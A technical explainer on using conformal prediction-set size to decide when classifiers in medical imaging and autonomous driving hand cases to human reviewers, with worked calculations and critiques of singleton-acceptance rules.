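# Prediction-Set Size as a Trigger for Human Intervention in Medical Imaging and Autonomous Driving

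## Prediction sets and the rule for calling in a person

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as tumour types for brain scans or kinds of road user for camera frames. Most classifiers return one label per picture. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the classifier's output into a prediction set, which is a group of labels that contains the right one at a rate the user chooses, such as 90% of the time. The size of this set can trigger human intervention. If the set contains exactly one label, the system acts alone. Otherwise, it hands the case to a radiologist, a safety driver or a remote operator. This handover is called escalation, and the share of cases handed over is the review rate.

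Suppose a classifier must sort a brain scan into one of four labels: glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour or no tumour. It gives glioma a probability of 0.48 and meningioma 0.41. A program that reports only its top label prints "glioma", as it would if glioma had scored 0.92, so the radiologist doesn't learn that the two tumours were nearly tied. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) compares the outputs a doctor might get. "Disease B" carries no measure of doubt. "Disease B, 75%" is better, if the 75% is accurate. With the set {B, D} at a 95% confidence level, the doctor knows to order the test that separates B from D.

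When a driving system keeps changing its label for an object, the changes can reveal uncertainty that no single label shows. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the street. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It labelled her first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It kept tracking her but never correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, its design relied on the operator to take control. The operator had been looking down at the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. The crash had several causes, and nothing in the NTSB's account shows that a prediction set would have prevented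 it.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

For every picture, a neural-network classifier gives each label a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Training doesn't guarantee that these numbers are accurate probabilities, and Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, warn that they may be "arbitrarily overfit or otherwise untrustworthy". A set therefore can't reliably be built by adding labels from the most probable downwards until their total passes 90%. When Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, tried this on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the coverage (the share of cases whose set contains the true label) fell short of the target.

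Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method, corrects the classifier's scores using a calibration set of labelled images that were not used in training. The user also picks a miscoverage level α, the share of cases in which the prediction set may miss the true label.

1. Train the classifier on one part of the data and keep n labelled cases aside for calibration.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that grows as label y fits picture x less well according to the classifier.
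3. Compute the score of the true label for each calibration case and sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. (Many papers write the same thing as the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/n quantile of the scores.)
4. For a new picture, compute the score of every possible label and put into the set each label whose score is at most q.

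The guarantee rests on one assumption, that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probabilities are the same in any order. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite archive are too, though they aren't independent (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*), so exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than the usual one of independent, identically distributed data. Scans from a different hospital's machine can violate the assumption.

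The proof assumes exchangeability. If there are no ties among the n calibration scores and the score of the new picture's true label, the new score is equally likely to occupy any of the n + 1 ranks. It therefore falls at or below the k-th smallest calibration score with probability k/(n + 1). The rounding in step 3 keeps this probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), regardless of the quality of the classifier.

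A bad classifier therefore still achieves the promised coverage, but its prediction sets are larger. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the extreme case, in which the scores are pure noise and each set is a random selection of labels, large enough to contain the true one at the promised rate. Coverage can be perfect even when set size gives no information about which images are hard, so good coverage alone doesn't show that set size is a useful signal for calling in a person.

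### A worked example with 19 images

With n = 19 calibration images and α = 10%, (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Suppose the score is one minus the probability of the label, and the 18th smallest is 0.70. A label then enters the set if its score is at most 0.70, which means its probability is at least 0.30. Three new images arrive, each with four possible labels.

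| Image | Probabilities of the four labels | Labels in the set | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.92, 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 | one | decide automatically |
| Second | 0.48, 0.41, 0.08, 0.03 | two | escalate |
| Third | 0.28, 0.27, 0.25, 0.20 | none | escalate |

The rule must be "escalate unless the set holds exactly one label". A set with one label is a singleton, so this is called the singleton rule. "Escalate if the set is large" would catch the second image but miss the third, whose set is empty. On the third image, the classifier barely does better than guessing, with its top label at 0.28, against 0.25 for a random pick among four. The empty set is also certain to be wrong, since the true label is one of the four and the set holds none of them.

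Software that fills in empty sets can undo the rule without anyone noticing. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) describes two ways to fill them. The simpler method inserts the top label from an ordinary classifier, which would turn the third image's set into a singleton, so the image would be handled automatically. The other lowers the thresholds step by step until no image has an empty set, while adding as few extra labels as possible. It can reveal ambiguity that the first method hides, and Sadinle and colleagues recommend it when the aim is to find ambiguous cases, as it is here.

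A calibration set of 19 images keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is too small for miscoverage levels below 5%. At α = 5%, the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores. Below 5%, the formula requires a 20th score, which does not exist, so the threshold becomes infinite, a convention that *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) spells out. Every set then contains every label, and a person sees every case. A 1% miscoverage level requires at least 99 calibration images to avoid this.

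The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets that might have been drawn, but a hospital draws only one. Angelopoulos and Bates show that the long-run coverage from a single calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For 19 images and α = 10%, this is Beta(18, 2). Its mean is 90%, but about one calibration set in twelve would give a true coverage below 80%. With 1,000 images, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about that many images for most purposes.

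### LAC, APS and RAPS

The score in the example, one minus the label's probability, is called LAC, after the "least ambiguous" classifiers of Sadinle and colleagues. They proved that if the probabilities are correct, keeping every label whose probability is above one common cutoff gives the smallest average set for a given overall coverage.

Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, objected to using the same cutoff for easy images, where one label has a probability near 1, and hard images, where all labels have similar and therefore low probabilities. For example, LAC keeps its sets small by not covering the third image. Angelopoulos and Bates likewise note that LAC tends to cover easy groups too often and hard groups too rarely.

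The remedy of Romano and colleagues, adaptive prediction sets (APS), uses a cumulative score. A label's score is its own probability plus that of every more probable label. On the second image, the second most probable label scores 0.48 + 0.41 = 0.89. The calibration step is the same as before. In the variant that Angelopoulos and Bates give, labels are added to the set from most to least probable until their total probability reaches the threshold. The label that reaches it is included, so the set is never empty. If calibration puts the APS threshold at 0.90, the three images get one, three and four labels. The third image, which had no labels under LAC, now has all four. The singleton rule makes the same decision for each image under both scores.

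The original APS randomly drops the last label from some sets to keep coverage from exceeding the target. In an example from Romano and colleagues, the top label has a probability of 0.6, the target is 50%, and the set is empty one time in six. For the first image, at a threshold of 0.90, the set would be empty about 2% of the time. An empty set under APS comes from an image with a dominant label, whereas under LAC it comes from an image without one. Escalating an empty APS set is harmless but wastes a reviewer's time, and readers need to know which score produced an empty set before taking it to mean "nothing fits".

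Regularised APS, or RAPS, adds a penalty for labels far down the ranking. Its score is the APS score plus λ × max(0, rank − k), where the user sets the weight λ and the rank k after which the penalty applies. With k = 5, the penalty is λ for the sixth label and 2λ for the seventh. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced RAPS because APS sets on ImageNet were too large. When there are a thousand labels, the order of those with tiny probabilities is mostly chance, and a few true labels ranked among them raise the APS threshold for every image. In their 2020 tests with one network at α = 10%, the average set shrank from 19 labels with APS to 2 with RAPS. RAPS kept its coverage because the calibration step uses the penalised score. Little can be inferred about human workload from this drop, because the singleton rule depends on the share of sets with exactly one label, and an average of 2 is compatible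 with many different shares. A task with four labels also has far fewer unlikely labels to remove.

When a system predicts a quantity instead of a label, the prediction set is an interval and its size is the interval's width. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) uses split conformal prediction in radiotherapy planning, where the predicted quantity is a radiation dose. A width-based trigger can't work with the simplest score, the distance between the predicted and the true value, because that score gives every case an interval of the same width. Dividing the distance by an estimate of how noisy the case is makes the width vary from case to case, so a width limit can pick out cases for review.

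### Overall, class-conditional and per-input coverage

The recipe guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all cases. The 95% is the rate at which prediction sets contain the true disease across all patients, and the rate may be much lower for patients like the one being diagnosed. Bellotti and Zhao therefore overstate the guarantee when they interpret the set {B, D} as meaning that the patient's disease is B or D with 95% probability. The accuracy of the singletons may also differ from 1 − α.

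Class-conditional coverage is stricter than overall coverage because the set must contain the true label at the chosen rate within each true class, among the cancers as well as among the healthy scans. Sadinle and colleagues use a simple two-class model to show why overall coverage is no substitute. The common class makes up 95% of cases. Each case has one measurement, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −1 for the common class and +1 for the rare one. If the classifier has the exact probabilities and the LAC cutoff is 0.5, every case gets exactly one label, so the singleton rule escalates nothing. Overall coverage is about 96%, but coverage is above 99% within the common class and about 32% within the rare class. If the rare class were a disease, the system would miss about two in three patients and refer none of them to a doctor, despite its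 96% overall coverage.

The standard fix is class-conditional (Mondrian) calibration, which runs step 3 separately on the calibration cases of each class and gives each label its own threshold. This requires enough examples of every class. At α = 10%, a label with fewer than nine calibration cases gets an infinite threshold and enters every set. The protection matters most for rare diseases, but enough cases of these are the hardest to collect. The same method works for groups defined in advance, such as age bands or scanner models.

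A patient would want per-input coverage, which means that prediction sets contain the truth at the chosen rate for every possible input, including that patient's scan. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates how overall coverage can fall short of this with a doctor whose predictions hold for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, because accurate predictions for older patients keep the average high. Earlier theorems had already shown that no useful method can guarantee per-input coverage without assumptions about the data, since no amount of data can rule out that the truth might behave differently at exactly the input in hand. For a classifier whose inputs vary continuously, the only sets with such an assumption-free guarantee are trivial ones that list every label, so the singleton rule would call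 in a person for every case.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement for measured quantities: 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population, whether or not anyone has identified it. They proved that no method can do meaningfully better than the crude solution of demanding 99.5% coverage overall and accepting very wide intervals. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still starts from the impossibility of strict per-input coverage. Methods can still approximate such coverage, as APS is meant to do, or guarantee coverage for a limited list of groups.

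### Ambiguity, novelty and the older reject option

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer dates from the 1950s. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters blurred by wear and noise, and looked for the system with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow followed it in 1970 with a paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Chow's rule rejects a case when the probability of its most likely label falls below a threshold. Answering only above such a confidence threshold is also called selective classification. Conformal prediction came from a different line of research. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed it in the 1990s, and the split version dates from 2002.

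For a task with two labels, the singleton rule with the LAC score is Chow's rule. At any cutoff, a set has one label exactly when the larger probability is high enough, so conformal prediction changes how the threshold is picked but not how cases are ranked. With more labels, the two rules can disagree. At the cutoff of 0.30 from the worked example, an image with probabilities 0.62, 0.31, 0.04 and 0.03 has two labels in its set and goes to a person. An image with 0.45, 0.29, 0.25 and 0.01 has one, so the system decides it alone, although its top label is less probable than the first image's. Chow's rule would never accept the second image while rejecting the first. It is hard to see why a radiologist would want this ordering.

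*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) organizes its survey of the field around two reasons to reject a case, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when several labels fit, because the classes overlap or the model is too crude to separate them. A case is novel when the image is unlike anything in the training data, for example because it shows a rare condition or an object nobody thought to include, or because a sensor is broken. The distinction matters to the person who takes over, because a short list of rival diagnoses is a useful starting point for an ambiguous scan but a misleading one for a novel scan.

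In the two-label system of *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025), only a set with one label counts as an answer. A set with both labels is rejected as ambiguous, and an empty set is rejected as novel. Whether set size separates these two reasons depends on the score. With LAC, an image with a probability of 0.5 for each label gets both labels if the cutoff is 0.45 and neither if it is 0.55. The cutoff depends on the α that the user picks, so the same image can be rejected as ambiguous at one α and as novel at another. Sadinle and colleagues list anomalous inputs as one source of empty sets, along with a high permitted error rate and classes that are easy to tell apart.

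The third image in the worked example has the same problem. Its flat probabilities could come from a blurred scan of any of the four conditions or from a fifth condition that the classifier has no label for. Worse, the classifier may assign 0.92 to one label for a novel image that belongs to none, because its probabilities must sum to 1 across the labels it knows. The prediction set then contains only that label, and no person is called in. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that compares each input with the training data before it reaches the classifier. Such a filter can stop a novel image whatever probabilities the classifier would have given it.

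## What coverage says about the cases decided automatically

A 95% coverage target allows prediction sets to miss the true label in 5% of all cases, including those a person decides. The system decides only the cases whose set contains a single label, and its error rate on those can be well above 5%. In a task with two labels, for example, a set that contains both always includes the true one, so all the misses occur in the other cases.

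### The singleton error formula

Suppose the task is to tell tumour from no tumour, and the sets miss the true label in exactly a share α of cases. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the error rate of the singletons by sorting the cases by set size. An empty set always misses. A set with both labels never does. A singleton misses when its one label is wrong. The misses therefore add up as

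α = share of empty sets + share of wrong singletons.

Subtracting the empty sets and dividing by the share of singletons gives

singleton error = (α − share of empty sets) / share of singletons.

At α = 5%, 1,000 cases produce 50 misses on average. The error rate of the automatic decisions depends on the sizes of the prediction sets.

| Singletons | Sets with both labels | Empty sets | Wrong singletons | Singleton error |
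|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 600 | 400 | 0 | 50 | 8.3% |
| 600 | 380 | 20 | 30 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 900 | 0 | 50 | 50% |

All four rows have 95% coverage. The last row shows what would happen if a classifier assigned probabilities at random and the two labels were equally common. Its singletons are wrong half the time, so it can reach 95% coverage only by giving both labels to 90% of cases. When there are no empty sets, a worse classifier sends more cases to people and is also wrong more often on the cases it decides automatically. Empty sets lower the singleton error, as in the third row, because they count toward the 5% of misses that the coverage level allows, but people review those cases.

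The formula is an equality only if the miscoverage is exactly α. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove the equality for a version of conformal prediction that breaks ties at random and receives the true label after every case, which a hospital can rarely provide. Split conformal prediction guarantees a miscoverage of at most α, averaged over calibration sets, so for that method the formula gives an upper bound. In the second row, an average of up to 50 automatic decisions, or 8.3% of them, may be wrong.

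With more than two labels, the formula gives only an upper limit on the singleton error, even if the miscoverage is exactly α, because a set can hold several labels and still miss the correct one. For example, the set {glioma, meningioma} misses when the patient has a pituitary tumour. If 20 of the 50 misses are sets with several labels, the radiologist gets 20 shortlists that omit the correct diagnosis, and only 30 of the 600 singletons are wrong, or 5%. The coverage target doesn't determine this split, so the singleton error could be anything from zero to 8.3%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest handling more labels with one yes/no model per label. The formula then applies to each yes/no answer, but a diagnosis combines several answers, and their errors can add up.

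The formula also counts missed tumours and false alarms together, but class-conditional calibration limits the missed tumours separately. If 50 of the 1,000 patients have a tumour and α is 5%, the system wrongly clears at most 2.5 of them on average. The exact singleton error for each true class cannot be calculated, because nobody can count the empty sets among tumour patients without knowing who those patients are. For groups known beforehand, such as men and women, the counts are available, and the formula works within each group if each has its own calibration.

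### The objection to accepting singletons

In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) say that keeping only the singletons to raise accuracy is an incorrect application of conformal prediction. They found this practice in several publications, including a study of prostate biopsies. They argue that coverage neither controls the accuracy of singletons nor ensures that singletons are more accurate than the remaining cases.

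Their example compares two systems, each with two possible labels and 90% coverage. The first gives a correct single label in 80% of cases, a wrong single label in 10% and both labels in 10%, so eight of every nine automatic decisions are right. The second gives both labels in 90% of cases and a wrong single label in 10%, so all its automatic decisions are wrong.

The formula reproduces both error rates, 11% and 100%. Apart from α, it needs only the shares of singletons and empty sets, which anyone can count without knowing any true labels. An operator who saw singletons in 10% of cases at α = 10% would know that all of them might be wrong. Conformal prediction therefore does give a bound on accuracy for small sets, though the bound may be too weak to use. Mehrtens and colleagues go too far when they write that it can't guarantee any accuracy for these sets, but they are right that choosing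 α doesn't set the error rate of the automatic decisions, since that rate also depends on how many singletons result.

Mehrtens and colleagues' second system is unusual because its most confident predictions are all wrong. They concede that in practice singletons are often more accurate than other cases, and their own test on skin lesions confirmed this. They attribute the higher accuracy to the neural network's confidence score, and conclude that the conformal step adds nothing beyond accepting the most confident predictions.

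### The singleton rule as a confidence threshold

With two labels and the LAC score, the singleton rule is Chow's rule, which simply accepts the most confident predictions. Let p be the larger of the two probabilities, and let c be the cutoff that a label's probability must reach to enter the set. If c is at most one half, the top label always enters, and the other stays out when 1 − p is below c, or equivalently when p is above 1 − c. If c is above one half, the second label can never enter, and the top one enters when p is at least c. In both cases, the system decides automatically when p clears a confidence threshold equal to the larger of c and 1 − c.

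Cutoffs of 0.30 and 0.70 therefore lead to the same automatic decisions and the same errors, except for ties at exactly 0.70. The reviewer of an escalated case receives both labels at a cutoff of 0.30 and an empty set at 0.70. Raising α from zero reduces escalation only until c reaches one half, where every case gets a singleton and α equals the classifier's ordinary error rate. Raising α further increases escalation again because some sets are then empty.

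With more labels, a LAC set has one label exactly when the top probability is at least c and the runner-up's is below c. If c is above one half, the runner-up's probability is always below it, so the rule is again a threshold on the top probability. If c is lower, the runner-up matters too, so LAC can differ from Chow's rule. APS without random removals always follows Chow's rule, because its set has one label exactly when the top probability alone reaches the threshold.

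A coverage target is an awkward way to set such a threshold. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) notes that any conformal predictor becomes a selective classifier if it abstains whenever its prediction set doesn't contain exactly one label. But if abstentions are recorded as empty sets, they count as misses, so the coverage target limits errors and abstentions combined. Statisticians have proposed several ways to estimate or limit the errors alone.

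### Estimating the error from unlabelled cases

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues keep the ordinary prediction sets and estimate the singleton error afterwards. The system processes a batch of n new cases with two possible labels, counts e empty sets and s singletons, and computes (nα − e)/s, which doesn't require labeling the batch. The calculation takes little computation, so a hospital can repeat it for many values of α, plot the estimated error against the review rate, and pick a point on the curve. Some review rates may be unattainable. In one of their tests, on 1,055 chemicals, no value of α produced singletons in more than about 40% of cases, so a person would have had to review at least about 60%.

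The term nα is the expected number of misses, and the actual number varies from batch to batch. The estimate is therefore noisy when there are few singletons, and it turns negative if the batch contains more than nα empty sets. More seriously, the calculation uses no true labels from the batch. Suppose a new scanner raised the real miscoverage from 5% to 12%. A batch of 1,000 cases with 600 singletons and no empty sets would then contain about 120 wrong decisions, or 20% of the singletons, but the estimate would still be 8.3%.

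For a calibration set that stays in use, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give a high-probability version. It builds the sets at a stricter level,

α′ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2h),

where h is the number of calibration cases and δ is the accepted risk of drawing an unlucky calibration set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true miscoverage is then at most α, and the singleton error is at most (α − share of empty sets) / share of singletons. (Their printed bound has α′ in the numerator, which is tighter than their derivation supports.) The correction is severe. With α and δ both at 5%, α′ is about 1.1% for 1,000 calibration cases, and for fewer than 600 it is negative, so the method can't be used.

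### Testing the accuracy of a threshold

Mehrtens and colleagues recommend dropping prediction sets and testing a confidence threshold directly, with a procedure from Angelopoulos and Bates. The procedure starts with a strict threshold and gradually lowers it. At each step it takes the calibration images whose top probability passes the threshold, counts the wrong labels among them, and computes the upper end of a confidence interval for the true error rate. It stops before that upper end exceeds α, which here is the permitted error rate among the automatic decisions alone. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the top label is correct for at least a share 1 − α of the cases that pass. This guarantee doesn't depend on the number of labels.

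Whether a threshold can pass depends on the amount of data. Suppose α and δ are both 5%. If 600 calibration images clear the threshold and 12 of them have the wrong label, the observed error is 2% and the upper end is about 3.2%, so the threshold passes. If only 60 images clear it and one is wrong, the observed error falls to 1.7%, but the upper end is 7.7%, so the threshold fails. Even with no errors, at least 59 images must clear the threshold to support a 5% limit, and 299 to support a 1% limit.

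Mehrtens and colleagues ran the procedure on images of seven skin conditions and on tissue slides with and without tumour. They used 500 calibration images for the skin conditions, and 1,000 and then 10,000 for the slides. Rejecting more cases raised the guaranteed accuracy up to a point, after which it fell because too few images remained for a tight bound. On the slides, 10,000 calibration images allowed higher guaranteed accuracies than 1,000.

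A system can also combine the two approaches. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to accept cases and a second to set the size of the prediction set for the accepted ones. The method selects the pair of thresholds that gives the smallest sets while meeting targets for the share of cases accepted and for their error rate. This suits tasks where a short list of labels is enough to act on.

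### Correcting prediction sets for the selection

Picking cases by their prediction sets and then trusting those sets is a form of selection bias, which can be large. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug discovery example in which, at α = 1%, more than 30% of the compounds whose prediction set was {active} were inactive.

A remedy called JOMI recomputes each selected case's prediction set by comparing the case only with calibration cases that the same rule would have selected. It can be applied to cases selected because their sets are singletons.

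1. Build ordinary prediction sets and select the new cases that have singletons.
2. For a selected case, try out each possible label in turn. For each label, find the calibration cases that the rule would also select if they traded places with the new case.
3. Compute a threshold from the scores of those calibration cases alone. Keep the label if its score is at most this threshold.

Given that the rule has selected a case, the recomputed set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. Jin and Ren prove this assuming that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, given the inputs of any other new cases, and that the selection does not depend on the order of the calibration cases. The guarantee holds even if only one new case arrives.

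However, the recomputed set may contain more than one label. If the system then acts only on the sets that are still singletons, it selects a second time, and the guarantee doesn't cover that second selection. The same problem arises with interval widths. Jin and Ren predicted how long patients would stay in intensive care, using 3,000 records for calibration and 2,000 for testing, and selected the patients whose intervals were at most five days wide. The ordinary intervals for these patients could fall short of the target coverage. JOMI restored the coverage by widening the intervals, which can push an interval past the five-day limit used for selection.

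Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, avoid this by choosing the cases and building their sets together. They limit the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of selected cases in a batch whose sets miss the true label. This share counts as zero if no cases are selected. Their method finds the smallest error level at which each of the m cases in the batch has a set with at most one label. It then selects the largest number ℓ of cases for which this level is at most αℓ/m, where α is the target false coverage rate, and builds their sets at level αℓ/m.

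Suppose α is 5% and the method selects 500 of 1,000 cases. It builds the sets at 2.5%, which allows about 25 misses in the whole batch, a number equal to 5% of the 500 selected cases. The stricter level offsets the effect of dividing by the share of singletons, which raised the error to 8.3% in the earlier example.

Gazin and colleagues prove that the false coverage rate is at most α if all cases are drawn independently from one source. They also give its exact value for two labels under mild technical conditions, α(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹), where p is the classifier's ordinary error rate and n is the number of calibration cases. With p = 3% and 1,000 calibration cases, this is practically α, so the method uses almost all of the permitted error. A variant with class-conditional calibration keeps the rate at or below α when a disease is more common in use than in the calibration set, provided the images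 within each class still come from the same distribution.

Their method fills every empty set with the top label, so it automates some cases that the singleton rule would escalate. The limit still holds, because filling an empty set can only reduce the number of misses. A test on small photographs of birds, cats and dogs at α = 10% selected prediction sets with fewer than three labels, or sets without "bird". Selecting among ordinary prediction sets without a correction gave a false coverage rate about 50% above the target, while the corrected methods stayed within the target. The test didn't select singletons alone, so the 50% figure doesn't measure their error.

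The false coverage rate offers no protection for a batch of one, such as when a driving system must decide about each frame as it arrives. Jin and Ren point out that the rate then equals the probability that the case is selected and its prediction set misses the true label, and any ordinary prediction set keeps that probability at or below α. In the example of Mehrtens and colleagues, the system whose singletons are all wrong would satisfy a 10% limit.

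Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, look for the rule of this kind that reports as many correct sets as possible, with a preference for small ones, while keeping the false coverage rate at or below α. Their example is a clinic that classifies patients as healthy or sick and refers the ambiguous ones for further tests. If the system may report only singletons, the best rule is a threshold on the top probability, for any number of labels. The method in *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) also accepts a case when its largest estimated probability is high enough. Both papers on prediction sets thus reach the kind of rule that Mehrtens and colleagues recommend.

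The batch version picks the lowest threshold t for which

[(1 + wrong calibration cases above t) / (n + 1)] ÷ [new cases above t / m] ≤ α.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 new ones. A threshold with 24 wrong calibration cases and 500 new cases above it has a ratio just under 5%, so it qualifies at α = 5%. The false coverage rate of the batch is then at most α.

For cases that arrive one at a time, Solomon and colleagues compute the threshold from the calibration set alone, which weakens the guarantee for a finite calibration set. The guarantee then limits the probability that the system both decides a new case and gets it wrong. If the system decides only 10% of cases, a 5% limit allows half of its decisions to be wrong. They also prove, under further assumptions, that the false coverage rate meets its target as the training and calibration sets grow. In their simulations,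 the two versions had almost the same error rates. Ordinary prediction sets didn't always fail in these tests, and on photographs from ten classes they happened to stay below the 10% target without correction.

### Calibrating once

The guarantees for selected cases, like ordinary coverage, are averages over the calibration sets that might have been drawn. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that such an average describes a clinic that recalibrates with fresh data before each use. A real clinic calibrates once, or rarely, and then applies the same threshold to many patients.

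In one experiment, a classifier was trained on 10,000 images of colon tissue with nine tissue types, then calibrated many times with small sets of other images. The coverage of each calibration was measured on separate data. With 10 calibration images, average coverage was above the 90% target, but 19% of the calibrations fell below 85%. The shortfall disappeared at 200 images. The Beta distribution for the coverage of a single calibration set predicts nearly the same result, with about 20% of calibrations below 85% for 10 images and between 1% and 2% for 200. The finding should therefore carry over to other tissues and classifiers.

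A shortfall in coverage raises the error rate more among singletons than across all cases. In a two-label task with no empty sets, only singletons can miss the true label. If 600 of 1,000 cases are singletons, 16.7% of the automatic decisions are wrong at 90% coverage and 25% are wrong at 85%.

The accuracy test of Angelopoulos and Bates already accounts for an unlucky calibration set through δ. For ordinary prediction sets, Kladny and colleagues cite a guarantee that applies to a single calibration set, but consider it useful only when that set is very large. The formula for this guarantee is less demanding at common sizes than their view suggests. To be 95% sure of at least 95% coverage, a hospital with 1,000 calibration images can build its sets at an α just under 4%, far less strict than the 1.1% from the cruder formula of Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues. With 100 images it needs an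 α just under 3%, and with fewer than 59 it would have to list every label for every patient. A lower α makes the sets larger, and in a two-label task without empty sets, every single-label set that gains a label becomes another case for a person to review.

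## Coverage, set size and the amount of human review

Lowering α to raise coverage enlarges the prediction sets because calibration then sets the threshold at a higher quantile of the scores. Each set keeps all its earlier labels and may gain more. The last few percentage points of coverage usually add the most labels, because the threshold must rise above the scores of calibration images that the classifier got badly wrong, and a threshold that high also lets in many wrong labels on other images.

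The review rate usually rises with coverage, but it can also fall. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe each case by the range of α in which its set has exactly one label. For example, a scan's "no tumour" label might drop out when α reaches 4% and its "tumour" label at 30%. The set then contains both labels below 4%, only "tumour" between 4% and 30%, and no labels above 30%. The review rate at any α is the share of cases whose range doesn't include that α.

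### Error-reject curves

The two-class model of Sadinle and colleagues gives exact numbers for this trade-off. Suppose the two classes are now equally common, the classifier outputs the true class probabilities, and the score is LAC.

| α | Sets with both labels | Empty sets | Review rate | Singleton error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62% | 0% | 62% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 31% | 0% | 31% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 14% | 0% | 14% | 11.6% |
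| 15.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15.9% |
| 20% | 0% | 8% | 8% | 13.4% |
| 30% | 0% | 23% | 23% | 9.1% |

In the first four rows, as α increases, fewer cases go to human review and more errors get through. Once α exceeds the classifier's ordinary error rate of 15.9%, empty sets raise the review rate again.

An error-reject curve plots the singleton error against the review rate, with one point for each α. In this model the curve doubles back, because α = 30% leads to the same automatic decisions as α = 7%.

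With other scores, two values of α can give the same review rate but different error rates. This happened when Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues ran a test on chemicals, using a score based on the distance to the nearest known chemical of each class. They advise picking the smaller α in such cases because it gives the lower error rate.

Coverage alone isn't enough to determine how much human review is needed. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) uses electrical recordings of the uterus, not images, to predict whether a baby will be born early. Coverage was close to the 90% target, but 72.7% of the prediction sets contained both outcomes. The other 27.3% were singletons, and by the singleton error formula, 37% of them would be wrong if coverage were exactly 90%.

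A clinic can also start from the set size it can handle. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) describes a method that fixes a size limit, such as five labels, and reports the resulting coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction doesn't permit this, because its guarantee requires the user to pick α before seeing the calibration scores. The method replaces the usual threshold with e-values, which measure evidence and let the user pick α afterward, with a guarantee that holds on average. A size limit shortens the list a reviewer reads but doesn't limit the number of cases sent for review, because a set of five labels still goes to a person.

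### Small sets and few escalations

With two labels and no empty sets, the average set size is one plus the review rate, so the score that gives the smallest sets also gives the fewest escalations. With more labels, this may not be true. Suppose 100 brain scans each have four possible labels, and one score gives 60 singletons and 40 pairs while another gives 80 singletons and 20 sets with all four labels. The average size is 1.4 for the first score and 1.6 for the second, but the first sends 40 scans to a radiologist and the second sends 20.

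Most scores aim for small sets. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, designed one that aims for singletons. Their method, SOCOP, starts from the problem of minimizing

share of sets with more than one label + λ × average set size

while keeping coverage at 1 − α or more. The weight λ sets how much the average size matters. They use this problem only to derive a nonconformity score, and then run the usual split conformal calibration, so the coverage guarantee is unchanged.

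For each image, the score weighs the probability that the set covers against a penalty for the set's size. In the worked example, the scan has probabilities of 0.48, 0.41, 0.08 and 0.03. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 per label, plus 1 if the set contains more than one label.

| Labels in the set | Total probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.3 |
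| 4 | 1.00 | 1.4 |

Going from one label to two increases the penalty by 1.1 and the probability covered by 0.41, a ratio of 2.68 per unit of probability. Going from one label to three increases the penalty by 1.2 and the probability covered by 0.49, a ratio of only 2.45. A set of two is therefore never optimal for this scan, and its set grows directly from one label to three.

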